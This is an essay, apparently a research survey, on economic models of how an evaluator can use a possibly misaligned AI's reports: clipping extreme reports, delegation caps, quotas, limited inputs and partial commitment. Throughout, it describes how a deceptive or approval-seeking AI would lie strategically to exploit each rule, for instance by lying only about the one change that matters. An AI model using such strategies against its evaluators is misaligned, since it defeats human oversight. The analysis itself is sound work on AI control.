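Suppose an evaluator has to estimate the probability that a software change is safe. If the estimate is a, the evaluator's loss is the squared error, which is (1 − a)² if the change is safe and a² if it is unsafe. The prior is 1/2, the AI's belief is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the evaluator has no other evidence. Ignoring the AI gives an average loss of 0.25. Trusting an AI known to be truthful would still give an average loss of 0.167, because the AI is often unsure itself.

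The problem is symmetric, so the region runs from 1 − h to h for some upper limit h. A misaligned AI does the most damage by pushing the evaluator to the wrong end of this region. It reports a value above h when it believes the change is probably unsafe, and a value below 1 − h when it believes the change is probably safe.

At the best upper limit, h equals the average belief that actually lies behind reports above h. If that average were higher, the evaluator would gain by raising the limit, and if it were lower, by reducing it. A truthful AI sends such a report with probability 1 − h, and its average belief is then (1 + h)/2. A misaligned AI sends one half of the time, and its average belief is then 1/4. So

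h = [q(1 − h)(1 + h)/2 + (1 − q)/8] / [q(1 − h) + (1 − q)/2].

Multiplying out gives 4qh² − 4(1 + q)h + 3q + 1 = 0, and the root that lies between 0 and 1 is

h = (1 + q − √((1 − q)(1 + 2q))) / (2q).

By symmetry, the lower limit is 1 − h. The upper limit h is about 0.67 when q = 0.8 and about 0.76 when q = 0.9. When q = 1/2, both limits equal 1/2 and the region shrinks to the prior.

The table compares this rule, which *clips* extreme reports, with the fixed discount, which shrinks every report towards the prior by the same proportion. The last four columns give the largest average loss that a misaligned AI can cause. The fixed discount uses the best trust weight for each q.

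| q | Trust region | Ignore | Believe | Shrink | Clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.448 to 0.552 | 0.250 | 0.400 | 0.250 | 0.247 |
| 0.8 | 0.326 to 0.674 | 0.250 | 0.283 | 0.235 | 0.225 |
| 0.9 | 0.238 to 0.762 | 0.250 | 0.225 | 0.211 | 0.203 |
| 0.95 | 0.174 to 0.826 | 0.250 | 0.196 | 0.192 | 0.188 |

Believing an AI that is 80% likely to be truthful (q = 0.8) is worse than ignoring it, because a misaligned AI can push the estimate to 0 or 1. Shrinking and clipping both prevent this, but shrinking also distorts moderate reports, which a misaligned AI gains nothing by sending. At q = 0.8, a shrinking rule that keeps the estimate within the same limits as clipping, 0.326 and 0.674, has a trust weight of about 0.35. It turns a truthful report of 0.6 into 0.535, whereas clipping leaves it at 0.6. This distortion gives the evaluator no extra protection, because a misaligned AI can move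 the estimate equally far under both rules. Clipping is better than ignoring the AI once q exceeds 0.5, but shrinking is better only once q exceeds 0.6.

If the AI turns out to be truthful, the clipping rule for q = 0.8 also keeps more of the benefit of its information, 72% compared with 59% for the best shrinking rule. Clipping also gives a helpful AI no reason to exaggerate. A helpful AI that believes the probability is 0.6 gets an estimate of 0.6 by saying so, and one that believes it is 0.95 gets the highest estimate the rule allows. Under a fixed discount, both would do better by overstating.

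### A doctor with other evidence

Dworczak and Smolin apply the model to a doctor who decides whether to send a patient for further tests. An AI reads the patient's x-ray, and the doctor has separate evidence from an interview. Although the decision is yes or no, the limits are exactly those in the table if testing a sick patient is worth as much as sparing a healthy one the tests. The doctor's own evidence varies from patient to patient, so each change in the AI's report changes the decision for a few more patients, much as it would move a numerical estimate.

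At q = 0.8, the doctor treats an AI report of a 99% chance of illness as 67.4%. The patient then gets the tests unless the doctor's own evidence, on its own, puts the chance of illness below 32.6%. If the doctor fully trusted the AI, the patient would get the tests unless that evidence put the chance below 1%. The AI's report can therefore be strong evidence, but it can never settle the matter by itself. Dworczak and Smolin point out that hospitals mostly use imaging AI in a similar way, as a second reader or to decide which scans to look at first.

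Dworczak and Smolin prove that when one kind of mistake matters more, the region shifts towards beliefs where the evaluator's decision is less sensitive to new information. If it becomes more valuable to test the sick than to spare the healthy, the doctor will test in most cases where illness is at all likely, so errors in high reports do less harm. The doctor should then trust high reports more and low reports less. But the effect is small in this example. At q = 0.8, making it four times as valuable to make the right decision for a sick patient moves the region only from 0.326–0.674 to 0.329–0.678. Most of the doctor's extra caution comes from a lower threshold for testing, which falls from a 50% chance of illness to 20%.

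### Why the evaluator need not bind itself

Unlike a contrarian rule, clipping can be part of an equilibrium with an adversarial AI, so the evaluator doesn't have to commit to it in advance. If the evaluator and the misaligned AI are opponents in a zero-sum game, a *minimax theorem* implies that the evaluator does as well choosing its rule first as it would if the AI had to reveal its reporting policy first. Dworczak and Smolin use this to find a pair of policies that are best responses to each other. In that pair, the evaluator clips, which is also what it would do if it applied Bayes' rule to that misaligned AI's reports.

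In the worked case, with q = 0.8, about 361 of every 1,000 reports are above 0.674. The truthful AI sends 261 of these, with an average belief of 0.837, and the misaligned AI sends 100, with an average belief of 0.25. The average belief across all 361 is 0.674, so an evaluator who can't tell which AI sent a report does best to act on 0.674.

For this to hold after each report, not just on average, the misaligned AI has to concentrate its false reports at the extreme. In one version of the equilibrium, about 6% of the reports near 0.70 and 43% of those near 0.99 come from the misaligned AI. The extra false reports near 0.99 cancel the extra evidence in the truthful ones. Reports inside the region come only from the truthful AI, so the evaluator can take them at face value.

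A real misaligned AI may be less subtle. If it only ever reported 0 or 1, a report of 0.9 would have to be truthful, and an evaluator who knew this would accept it in full. But an evaluator who relies on the AI behaving this way loses the guarantee, because an AI that anticipated this could report 0.9 instead.

The general proof covers cases with finitely many possible beliefs and kinds of private evidence. For a yes-or-no state with a continuous range of beliefs, Dworczak and Smolin construct the equilibrium directly.

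### Below one half

When q is below one half, meaning the AI is more likely misaligned than not, the optimal rule for a yes-or-no fact is to ignore the AI's advice. Reversing the advice has the worst guarantee in the earlier accuracy table.

A misaligned AI can also lie just often enough that reversing its reports gains the evaluator nothing. Suppose the probability q that the AI is aligned is 0.4, and the AI knows whether each change is safe. If it lied every time it was misaligned, 60% of reports would be false, and an evaluator who believed the opposite of each report would be right 60% of the time. So a misaligned AI lies in only five sixths of its reports. Half of all reports are then true, whether the change is safe or unsafe, and the evaluator does no better than a coin toss by believing the reports or reversing them.

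Above one half this is impossible. Even if the misaligned AI always lies, most reports are still true.

### Many states

Dworczak and Smolin call the largest q at which a misaligned AI can still make every report worthless the *minimal viable alignment*. It is one half for a yes-or-no fact and can be far lower when there are more possibilities.

Suppose there are K equally likely states and the AI knows which is true. A report is worthless only if it is equally likely in every state. A truthful AI reports "1" in state 1, so that report has a probability of at least q in that state. To be worthless, it must have a probability of at least q in every other state too. The same applies to every other report. The probabilities of the K reports add up to 1 in any given state, so they can all be worthless only if Kq is at most 1. If q is 1/K or less, the misaligned AI can choose its reports so that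 each has a probability of 1/K in every state. The minimal viable alignment is therefore 1/K.

In the earlier example with one safe change among ten, an evaluator who ignores the AI picks the safe change 10% of the time. An evaluator who follows an AI with q = 0.2 is right at least 20% of the time, even though the AI is misaligned four times in five. The misaligned AI can't cancel out the truthful reports here because it has to divide its lies among nine wrong answers.

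But adding states doesn't always help. Whatever information the AI has, the minimal viable alignment lies between 1/N and 1/2, where N is the number of states, and Dworczak and Smolin show that every value in that range is possible. In one of their examples, the AI's beliefs are spread symmetrically over a ball around a central point, and the threshold is 1/2 however many states there are. For every belief the AI might hold, there is an equally extreme belief on the opposite side, so a misaligned AI can cancel each truthful report with its exact opposite. It can't do this when it names one of ten changes, because no other answer is the exact opposite of "number 7".

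The threshold is never above one half because scrambling reports cannot strengthen the differences between states. To cancel the truthful reports, a misaligned AI would have to produce the opposite differences at q/(1 − q) times their original strength, which is stronger than the original whenever q is above one half.

### When the only choice is yes or no

An evaluator with only two possible decisions and no evidence of its own gains little from a low threshold. In that case, clipping disappears and the best rule is almost always to trust every report or none.

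Let rejection earn 0. For each belief the AI might truthfully hold, work out what approval would earn on average. Let G be the average gain, counting the cases where approval is worthwhile and putting the others at zero. Let L be the average loss from approval in the remaining cases, counted the same way. The evaluator should trust the AI if q is above

max(L, G)/(L + G).

The derivation is short. A rule is fully described, for this purpose, by the lowest and highest probabilities of approval that a message can produce, x and y. A truthful AI should get y when approval is worthwhile and x when it isn't, while a misaligned AI will arrange the reverse. The worst-case payoff is

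x((1 − q)G − qL) + y(qG − (1 − q)L).

This is linear in x and y, so one of three extreme policies is always optimal: never approve, always approve, or do whatever the AI recommends. Approving half the time after a favourable report, for example, never does better than the best of the three.

If each change has a 0.5 prior probability of being safe, the AI knows which changes are safe, and the evaluator earns 1 for approving a safe change and −2 for approving an unsafe one, then G is 0.5 and L is 1. The threshold is therefore 1/1.5, or about 67%. At q = 0.8, following the AI guarantees the evaluator 0.2 per change. At q = 0.6, it guarantees only −0.1, so the evaluator should reject everything and earn 0.

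The threshold rises as the two options become less evenly matched. If approving an unsafe change lost 20 instead of 2, the threshold would be 95%. It is also high when most changes are safe. With the original payoffs and 95% of changes safe, an evaluator who ignores the AI approves everything, and should listen to the AI only if q is above 90%. This is because an aligned AI could help only by catching the few unsafe changes, while a misaligned one could block the many safe ones. The threshold is never below one half, however many states there are.

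Partial trust can therefore help an evaluator make a yes-or-no decision if the evaluator has some evidence of its own, as the doctor does.

### If q is wrong

All of these rules assume that q is known, and Dworczak and Smolin don't say how to find it for a real AI system. Overestimating q can leave an evaluator worse off than ignoring the AI. In the squared-error example, this happens to an evaluator who uses the region for q = 0.9 if the true value is below about 0.73, and to one who uses the region for q = 0.8 if it is below about 0.66. An evaluator who fully trusts the AI needs q to be at least 0.86 to do as well as one who ignores it.

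However, a lower bound on q is enough. For any fixed rule, the worst-case payoff cannot fall as q rises, because truthful reporting is already one of the policies a misaligned AI could choose. An evaluator who is confident that q is at least 0.8 can use the region for q = 0.8 and keep the whole guarantee, though the evaluator will be more cautious than necessary if q is higher.

Reading q as the share of the AI's statements that are true would be a mistake, because the model assumes that the AI's truthfulness does not depend on the case. A misaligned AI that tells the truth about 99 changes and lies about the one that matters most has a nearly perfect record, but the model counts all 100 of its reports as misaligned. An evaluator that set q at 0.99 because of that record would trust almost any report, including the false one.

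### If the AI's information is different

The evaluator must also know how well informed the AI is when truthful, though it doesn't know what the AI has observed in a particular case. How well informed a truthful AI is affects how suspicious an extreme report is. At q = 0.8, the upper limit is 0.674 if truthful beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a truthful AI is always certain, every report is extreme, 80% of them are right, and the limit is 0.8. If a truthful AI's beliefs are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, the limit falls to 0.587.

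Mistakes about how certain a truthful AI is seem less serious than mistakes about q, at least in this example. If an evaluator assumes that a truthful AI is always certain, and so uses limits of 0.2 and 0.8, when the AI's beliefs are really spread evenly, the worst-case loss is 0.236. It would be 0.225 with the right limits and 0.25 if the evaluator ignored the AI.

An evaluator in this model never gains by sharing its own evidence with the AI, because a misaligned AI could use it to choose more damaging reports. Fudenberg and Liang focus on what to show the AI, and in their model a designer restricts the AI's inputs.

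### Truthful but overconfident

Dworczak and Smolin assume that an aligned AI reports its beliefs truthfully. They note that the evaluator would do equally well with an aligned AI that chose its reports to maximise the evaluator's payoff. The assumption also rules out an AI that is sincere but overconfident, because the evaluator takes a truthful report of 0.6 to mean that 60% of such changes are safe.

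Clipping removes the effect of some of this error. At q = 0.8, the evaluator treats reports of 0.8 and 0.99 both as 0.674. But if the AI reports 0.65 when only 55% of such changes are safe, the report is inside the region, so the evaluator adopts the whole error. To keep the guarantee, an evaluator has to count an overconfident AI as misaligned and lower q accordingly.

### If the evaluator knows what a misaligned AI wants

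Assuming the worst case may be too pessimistic. An AI trained to win approval has no reason to call a safe change unsafe, so an evaluator who knows the AI's aim can believe unfavourable reports in full and clip only the favourable ones. In the squared-error example with q = 0.8, if a misaligned AI always wants the highest possible estimate, the lower limit disappears and the upper limit rises slightly, from 0.674 to 0.691.

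Knowing a misaligned AI's aim helps the evaluator only a little here. Against an approval-seeking AI, the one-sided rule has an average loss of 0.199, compared with 0.208 for the ordinary trust region. If the evaluator is wrong and the AI is adversarial, the one-sided rule's loss can reach 0.258, which is worse than ignoring the AI, while the trust region's loss never exceeds 0.225. The one-sided rule is better on average only if the evaluator is at least about 78% sure that a misaligned AI seeks approval.

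The clipped shape doesn't depend on an adversary. Dworczak and Smolin cite a model by Alonso and Padró i Miquel with two rival parties. Each may replace signals about a yes-or-no question, one to raise the public's belief and the other to lower it. In equilibrium, the public takes moderate messages at face value and treats extreme ones as if they lay at the edge of the moderate range.

In other models of partly credible senders, the sender decides what the truthful channel reveals, and more credibility can then hurt the receiver. In the central bank example from *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, by Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, a country's leader wants a firm to invest as much as possible. The economy is good or bad with equal probability. A large investment earns the firm 1 in a good economy and −1 in a bad one, and a small investment earns 3/4 and −1/4 respectively. The leader designs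 the bank's report in advance, but if the bank gives in to pressure, the leader chooses the message after learning the state of the economy.

If the bank always resists pressure, the leader designs a report that is right only three quarters of the time. The firm makes a large investment after good news and a small one after bad news, and earns 0.25 on average, the same as with no report. If the bank resists only two thirds of the time, that report would no longer persuade the firm to make a large investment, so the leader designs a fully accurate one. Good news is then wrong only when the bank has given in. The firm still makes a large investment after good news, but invests nothing after bad news, and earns 0.33 on average. The firm earns more when it trusts the bank less because the leader has to provide better information to persuade it.

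This works only if the bank resists at least two thirds of the time. If it resists even slightly less often, no report can persuade the firm to make a large investment, so the leader's average investment drops from 1.33 to 1 and the firm is back to earning 0.25. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* shows that such sudden drops occur for some prior and some level of credibility whenever the sender would benefit from being able to commit. In Dworczak and Smolin's model, by contrast, a higher q never hurts the evaluator, because a truthful AI always reports everything it believes.

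An experiment on a simple version of this setting partly supports the theory. In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) varied how firmly senders were committed and whether receivers could verify the messages. People generally responded to commitment in the direction the theory predicts, but some senders paid too little attention to it, which the researchers call *commitment blindness*. These senders revealed less than predicted when receivers couldn't verify their messages and more than predicted when receivers could.

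*Bayesian Persuasion under Partial Commitment* (Min, 2021) allows the sender's preferred decision to depend on the state, as it does for Crawford and Sobel's adviser with a constant bias. In Crawford and Sobel's standard example, with a uniform state and squared losses, both sides can do better when the sender's commitment binds with some probability than when it never binds (cheap talk), and better still when it always binds, whatever the size of the bias. So even an unreliable commitment from an AI with only a slight bias can help the evaluator, and treating that AI as an adversary would lose some of the benefit.

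A sender can also be partly credible because the evaluator can check some of its behaviour. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender that publicly commits to one experiment but can secretly run more and disclose only the results it likes. The sender can't do as well as a fully committed one if it would gain by choosing among the extra experiments' results and the receiver is unsure enough how many of them the sender can run.

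*Credible Persuasion* (2022) considers a receiver who can check only how often the sender uses each message. The sender may depart from its announced policy as long as these frequencies stay the same. Whether this check helps an evaluator depends on what the AI wants. An approval-seeking AI that has to call exactly 75% of changes "safe" gains nothing by switching labels, because it gets the same number of approvals either way. But an adversarial AI gains a great deal, because if half of all changes are safe, it can call every safe change "unsafe" and every unsafe one "safe", and the evaluator will still count equal numbers of each label.

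## Limiting the AI's choices and keeping some decisions open

The relabelling result implies that an AI's power over the evaluator depends only on which decisions its messages can bring about. An evaluator who wants protection therefore has to ensure that no message from the AI can bring about certain decisions.

Delegation theory asks which decisions those should be. In the basic model, which Bengt Holmström introduced in the late 1970s, the evaluator commits to a set D of permitted decisions, and the informed party takes whichever one it likes best. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) states the evaluator's problem as choosing D to maximise

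the average over states t of u(y(t), t),

where u is the evaluator's payoff and y(t) is the AI's favourite decision in D when the state is t. The evaluator can't pay the AI for good decisions, so its only means of control is the choice of D.

### Caps

In the earlier release example, the right share of users is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the AI always wants to release to ten percentage points more than that. If the AI can choose any share up to 100%, the evaluator's average squared error is 0.0093, less than a third of the 0.031 under the best cheap-talk equilibrium. A cap of 90% reduces the error slightly, to 0.0087. This is the best cap because the AI releases to 90% whenever the right share is between 80% and 100%, and the average right share in that range is 90%.

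When the right share is above 90%, the evaluator and the AI would both prefer a larger release than the cap allows. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) explains that the evaluator should still keep such a cap because the AI would use the extra freedom too often.

Delegation also works with a larger bias than cheap talk does. With a bias of 0.3, cheap talk conveys no information and the average squared error is 0.083, but a cap of 70% reduces it to 0.054. A cap helps until the bias reaches 0.5. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) characterises the best set of permitted decisions more generally, and shows that an unbroken interval is optimal when the two sides' preferences are close enough.

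Unlike the trust region, a cap works only if the evaluator commits to accepting any choice within it. Otherwise the evaluator would correct each choice for the AI's known bias, and the AI would exaggerate in response, as in cheap talk.

An AI that wants the largest possible release in every state always chooses the cap, so the evaluator learns nothing from its choice and does best to set the share at 50% itself. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) shows that no interval of permitted decisions can get information from an agent whose preferences don't depend on the state. It studies an alternative in which the principal either accepts the agent's proposal or falls back on an outside option.

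The evaluator may also not know what the AI will do when its favourite decision is off limits. *Robust Delegation* (Alonso, Gan and Hu, 2025) represents a decision with two parts as a point in a disk of radius 1. The evaluator wants to go in the same direction from the centre as the AI, but only part of the way, say 80%. If the evaluator knows that the AI will take the permitted point nearest its favourite, and that favourite is equally likely to be anywhere in the disk, it should confine the AI to a disk of radius 0.67. But an AI with unknown preferences might respond to the limit on distance by changing direction. The evaluator then does best to allow every point if it wants to go more than half as far as the AI, and to give the AI no choice if it wants to go less than half as far. Alonso and colleagues conclude that elaborate rules leave more room for manipulation when the agent's preferences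 are uncertain.

### Ranking and budgets

An evaluator who must decide on many changes can fix in advance how many will get each decision and let the AI choose only which ones. In *Aligned Delegation*, Frankel (2014) studies this approach for an evaluator who does not know the AI's bias.

Suppose there are nine changes, and the right percentage of users to receive each one is drawn independently and uniformly between 0% and 100%. The evaluator asks the AI to rank the changes, then releases the lowest-ranked one to 10% of users, the next to 20%, and so on up to 90%. The AI can't increase the total, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. As long as it prefers to give larger releases to changes that deserve them, it will rank the changes honestly, however strongly it favors release overall.

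Frankel calculates that ranking N changes captures (N − 1)/(N + 1) of what the evaluator would gain from knowing every state. For nine changes that is 80%, and the average squared error falls from 0.083 to 0.017. If the evaluator knows only that the AI favours larger releases in higher states, no other rule guarantees more. When decisions must be made one at a time, the evaluator can give the AI a list of shares to use once each, but this requires stronger assumptions about what the AI wants.

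If the evaluator knows that the AI's bias is constant but not how large it is, a budget is better. The AI may choose any shares that average 50%. With ten changes, the average squared error is about 0.009, roughly the same as under the best cap for a known bias of 0.1. A budget works poorly if the AI prefers extreme or middling decisions. Frankel's example is a teacher who must keep the class average at a B and gives every student a B.

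An adversary doesn't share the evaluator's ordering, so it would rank the nine changes backwards. The average squared error would then be 0.283, more than three times the error from ignoring the AI. If the AI ranks honestly with probability q and backwards otherwise, the rule beats ignoring it only when q is above 0.75. The evaluator can lower this threshold by narrowing the range of shares, and a narrow enough range beats ignoring the AI whenever q is above 0.5. At q = 0.8, the best range runs from 26% to 74% instead of from 10% to 90%.

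### Quotas and limited inputs

Ranking limits how many changes get each decision, but the AI can still use everything it knows to choose which changes get which decision. In the June 2026 version of their paper, Fudenberg and Liang also let the evaluator limit what the AI knows.

Their evaluator has to decide which patients to treat, and as before earns 1 for each correct treatment and loses 1 for each mistaken one. The evaluator knows what share of each group of patients the treatment helps. The AI also sees inputs such as scans or genetic markers, and chooses whom to treat. The evaluator can't check how the AI uses these inputs, but it can count treated patients, so it sets a quota for each group. It also chooses which inputs the AI sees, which determines how far the AI's estimate of a patient's chance of success can move from the group's average.

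Suppose the treatment helps a share p of a group, and the inputs keep the probability of success between a lower limit l and an upper limit h. At most a share

(p − l)/(h − l)

of the group can have the highest probability of success, h. Fudenberg and Liang set the quota at this share. An aligned AI then fills it with patients at h and earns the quota times (2h − 1). If the quota is no more than half the group, a misaligned AI can fill it with patients at l and earn the quota times (2l − 1).

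The table applies this to a group in which the treatment helps half the patients. Using the AI is better than treating nobody when q, the probability that the AI is aligned, is above the value in the last column.

| What the inputs reveal | Quota | Aligned AI | Misaligned AI | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly whom the treatment helps | 50% | +0.5 | −0.5 | 50% |
| Half have a 70% chance of success, half a 30% chance | 50% | +0.2 | −0.2 | 50% |
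| A quarter are certain to benefit, the rest have a one-third chance | 25% | +0.25 | −0.083 | 25% |
| Treat nobody | 0% | 0 | 0 | – |

Limiting the inputs evenly, from 0–100% to 30–70%, makes the AI less dangerous and less useful by the same amount. The uneven limits in the third row make the AI less dangerous and more useful than the 30–70% limits do. They let the AI identify patients who will certainly benefit, but not those who certainly won't.

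The evaluator needs both the quota and the uneven limits to get the break-even probability below one half. If the inputs were perfect, the possible loss would equal the possible gain, whatever the quota. If the AI had the inputs in the third row but no quota, a misaligned AI could treat all the patients who have a one-third chance and lose 0.25, as much as an aligned AI would gain. With the quota, it can treat only a third of those patients.

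Fudenberg and Liang prove that it is generally best to limit evidence for and against treatment unevenly. If the treatment helps less than half of a group, the evaluator should never restrict evidence that it will work for a patient, but may restrict evidence that it won't. If it helps more than half, the default is to treat everyone and the AI's job is to find the exceptions, so the evaluator should never restrict evidence that the treatment won't work, but may restrict evidence that it will.

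They also show that the groups to delegate first are those where the share of patients helped is closest to 50%. In one of their examples, the treatment helps 44% of one group, 70% of another and 10% of a third. Their results imply that delegation is worthwhile if q is above 10% in the first group, 29% in the second and 44% in the third. In the third group, the evaluator can't do much to limit the harm, because even if the AI knew nothing about individual patients, nine in ten of those it treated would not benefit.

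The ordering changes when one mistake is worse than the other. With the unequal stakes used earlier, the threshold for approving a change is a two-thirds probability of safety. The evaluator should then delegate a group of changes of which 95% are safe before a group of which 45% are safe, even though the 45% group is closer to the threshold. The order depends on the distance to the threshold relative to how far the evidence could move the estimate in that direction.

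A quota also protects the evaluator from an AI that misreports how many patients need treatment. In Fudenberg and Liang's earlier example, 40% of patients needed treatment, and a false report caused a loss of 0.6 per patient. A quota of 40% would have limited that loss to 0.4. The difference can be much larger. If the treatment helps only 10% of patients and the AI knows which ones, it can cause a loss of 0.9 without a quota but only 0.1 with a quota of 10%.

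In practice, the evaluator may struggle to tell how much an input reveals. Fudenberg and Liang let the evaluator choose any limits, and leave for future work which limits real inputs can achieve. A capable AI might also learn more from a scan than the evaluator thought possible. If the inputs in the third row, without the evaluator knowing, let a misaligned AI identify the patients who won't benefit, it could fill the 25% quota with them and cause a loss of 0.25 instead of 0.083.

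### Random menus

All of these rules are fixed and fully predictable, which may make them easier to exploit. But randomness alone doesn't help, since tossing a coin to decide whether to believe the AI or reverse its advice amounts to ignoring it.

An evaluator can instead choose at random which decisions to permit. In *Delegation without Priors*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) study an evaluator who knows the AI's bias but has no idea how likely each state is, and who therefore judges a rule by its average loss in the worst state. With a bias of 0.5, no fixed menu can bring this loss below 0.25, the same loss as releasing every change to 50% of users. The table shows what happens if the evaluator fixes the share at 25% with probability 1/3, and otherwise lets the AI choose any share from 50% to 100%.

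| Right share | Loss if the evaluator fixes 25% | Loss if the AI chooses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 50% | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 100% | 0.5625 | 0 | 0.1875 |

The two menus do badly in different states, so mixing them reduces the worst-case loss to 0.1875. This holds even though the AI sees the menu before it chooses.

The best random rule reduces the loss to about 0.166. It always allows a release to 41% of users and never allows anything between 41% and 59%. Sometimes it also allows a range of larger shares, with randomly drawn limits. The gap stops the AI from raising the release a little when the right share is zero, because the AI would then prefer 50%, which is equally far from 41% and 59%. The rule relies on knowing how the AI chooses between two options it doesn't want, which the evaluator in *Robust Delegation* doesn't know. Randomising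 also helps little when the bias is small. With a bias of 0.1, the worst loss is about 0.01 with or without it.

*Random Cap* (2026) studies a related rule in which the principal draws a cap at random and shows it to the agent. The random draw protects the principal against an unfavourable distribution of states, because no single distribution can be the worst for every cap.

### Leaving some decisions open

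Iakovlev (2026), in *Adversarial Elicitation*, considers an evaluator that, with a known probability, has to follow a rule it announced in advance. Otherwise, it is free to do whatever seems best given the AI's message. The AI sends this message without knowing whether the rule will apply. Iakovlev interprets the rule as an automated system and the free decisions as cases that a human takes over.

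Suppose a change is suitable either for all users (the high state) or for none (the low state), with equal probability. The AI wants the largest release in both states, and says "high" or "low". Half the time, the evaluator must follow a rule that releases the change to everyone after "high" and to nobody after "low". The other half of the time, the evaluator minimises its squared error, so it releases the change to a share of users equal to the probability it assigns to the high state after hearing the AI's report.

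Let H and L be the shares that the free evaluator chooses after "high" and "low". The AI's average release is

1/2 + H/2 if it says "high", and L/2 if it says "low".

The AI wants the same thing in both states, so if these amounts differed, it would always send the message that gives the larger one. It will use both messages only if the amounts are equal, which requires L − H = 1. Since both shares lie between 0 and 1, L must be 1 and H must be 0. The free evaluator releases to everyone only if it is certain that the state is high, and to nobody only if it is certain that the state is low. It must therefore be certain that the state is high when the AI says "low", and that the state is low when the AI says "high".

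In the only equilibrium where the AI uses both messages, it always says the opposite of the truth, and the free evaluator always understands it correctly. The rule rewards the AI for saying "high", so the AI will also use "low" only if the free evaluator rewards it equally for that. The free evaluator will do so only if "low" proves that the truth is high. Iakovlev calls this the *Socrates effect*.

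The free evaluator, unlike a contrarian, reverses the messages because it has worked out what they mean in this equilibrium. If the AI always told the literal truth, reversing its messages would be wrong every time.

### What the evaluator gains

The evaluator learns the state but can't make good use of it, because it makes the wrong decision every time its rule binds. Overall it is right half the time, the same as if it ignored the AI and always released to everyone or always to nobody. Its average squared error is 0.5, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by releasing every change to half the users.

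A milder rule leads to a smaller error. If the rule binds with probability c, the free evaluator's responses offset the rule's when the two release levels set by the rule differ by (1 − c)/c. With c = 0.9, these levels can be 56% of users after "high" and 44% after "low". The AI still reverses its messages, and the evaluator's average squared error is 0.278. In general, the error is at least 1/(4c), a bound that falls toward 0.25 as c approaches 1.

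No other rule would do better against this AI. An AI that always wants a larger release must get the same average release from every message it uses, so the average release can't depend on the state. An evaluator who minimises squared error therefore does best by releasing to 50% every time.

The evaluator can gain by offering a gamble if the AI dislikes risk. Iakovlev's example is an auditor scoring a bank that always wants a higher score but dislikes gambling on it. In the release example, suppose the AI's payoff is the square root of the share of users who receive the release. The evaluator can offer a certain release to 42% of users, or a gamble that releases to 67% with probability 0.79 and to nobody otherwise. Both options give the AI an average payoff of about 0.648, but the gamble has a higher average release of 53%. If the AI chooses the gamble in the high state and the certain release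 in the low state, the evaluator's average squared error falls from 0.25 to about 0.235.

An evaluator who always followed this rule couldn't count on the improvement, because the AI is indifferent between the two offers and might choose between them at random. Iakovlev proves that neither full commitment nor no commitment ever guarantees more than ignoring the AI. But if the evaluator leaves a small share of decisions open and adjusts the rule to balance them, the AI has to reveal the state whenever it uses both messages. The evaluator can then bring its error as close to 0.235 as it likes.

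When there are more than two possible states, the evaluator can be sure of learning only the answer to a yes-or-no question. In an example with three types of insurance customer, the insurer's payoff is 0.21 without communication, a guaranteed 0.23 with partial commitment, and 0.27 in the best equilibrium under full commitment.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Iakovlev's guarantee doesn't cover an AI that sends the same message in every state. He excludes such strategies by assumption, citing experimental evidence that people avoid them, and acknowledges that partial commitment cannot eliminate them. But a capable AI would have good reason to use one. In the example where the rule binds half the time, an AI that always says "high" gets everyone released when the rule binds and 50% released when it doesn't. That averages 75%, compared with 50% in the equilibrium that reveals the state.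 Always saying "high" also gives the evaluator an average squared error of 0.375, again worse than ignoring the AI.

The balance between the rule and the free decisions must also be exact. If the rule releases to everyone after "high" and to nobody after "low", but binds 51% of the time instead of 50%, the free evaluator can't fully offset the advantage the rule gives to "high", so the AI always says "high". If the rule binds only 40% of the time, the AI can still use both messages, but L and H need to differ by only two thirds, so at least one message must leave the evaluator unsure of the state. The AI's belief about the probability matters as much as the true figure, since the AI chooses its message based on what it expects.

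Full revelation also requires the free evaluator's decision to be a matter of degree. If the free evaluator could only approve or reject, it would approve whenever the high state was more likely than not. The AI would then only need the word "low" to make the high state slightly more likely than the low one, so it could withhold most of its information.

The argument applies to an approval-seeking AI but not to an adversary. It relies on the AI's payoff from each message being the same in both states, so a single condition keeps the AI indifferent in both. An adversary wants a large release in the low state and a small one in the high state. If it expected the free evaluator to reverse its messages, the average release would be 50% whatever it said, but it would still care how the evaluator's errors were distributed. With squared error, it would prefer a release that was completely wrong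 half the time to one that was always moderately wrong.

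## Demanding evidence and hearing opposed advisers

An AI that can say anything, whatever the truth is, can exploit an evaluator who interprets its words by a fixed rule. It has less freedom if the evaluator ignores unsupported claims and responds only to evidence, such as a test the evaluator can rerun. Economists call communication *disclosure* when the sender can withhold evidence but cannot forge it.

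An evaluator who demands evidence can distrust claims, silence or both. An evaluator who distrusts claims gives no weight to a statement without proof. One who distrusts silence thinks worse of a change when the AI doesn't prove something good about it that the AI could have proved if it were true. Economists who write about skepticism usually mean distrust of silence. *Robust Pricing for Quality Disclosure* (2024) defines skepticism as the receiver's belief when nothing is disclosed.

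### How silence gives the AI away

Suppose the right share of users to receive a software change is equally likely to be 10%, 20%, 40% or 100%. The AI knows the share and can prove it, but it wants the largest possible release whatever the right share is. Neither a cap on the release nor cheap talk would get any information out of such an AI.

If the AI never disclosed anything, the evaluator would release every change to 42.5% of users, the average share that changes deserve. An AI whose change deserved 100% would then gain by proving it. Once the best changes come with proof, the evaluator would expect less of a change without it, so an AI with the next-best change would have a reason to prove it too.

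| Changes the AI stays silent about | Release after silence | Change the AI would now rather prove |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20%, 40%, 100% | 42.5% | 100% |
| 10%, 20%, 40% | 23.3% | 40% |
| 10%, 20% | 15% | 20% |
| 10% | 10% | None |

At the end of this process, called *unravelling*, even silence reveals the state. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) proves the general result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data and wants to sell as much as possible. His report can be as vague as he likes, but it must be true. In equilibrium, the buyer assumes the worst consistent with the report, and the salesman conceals nothing that matters to the buyer.

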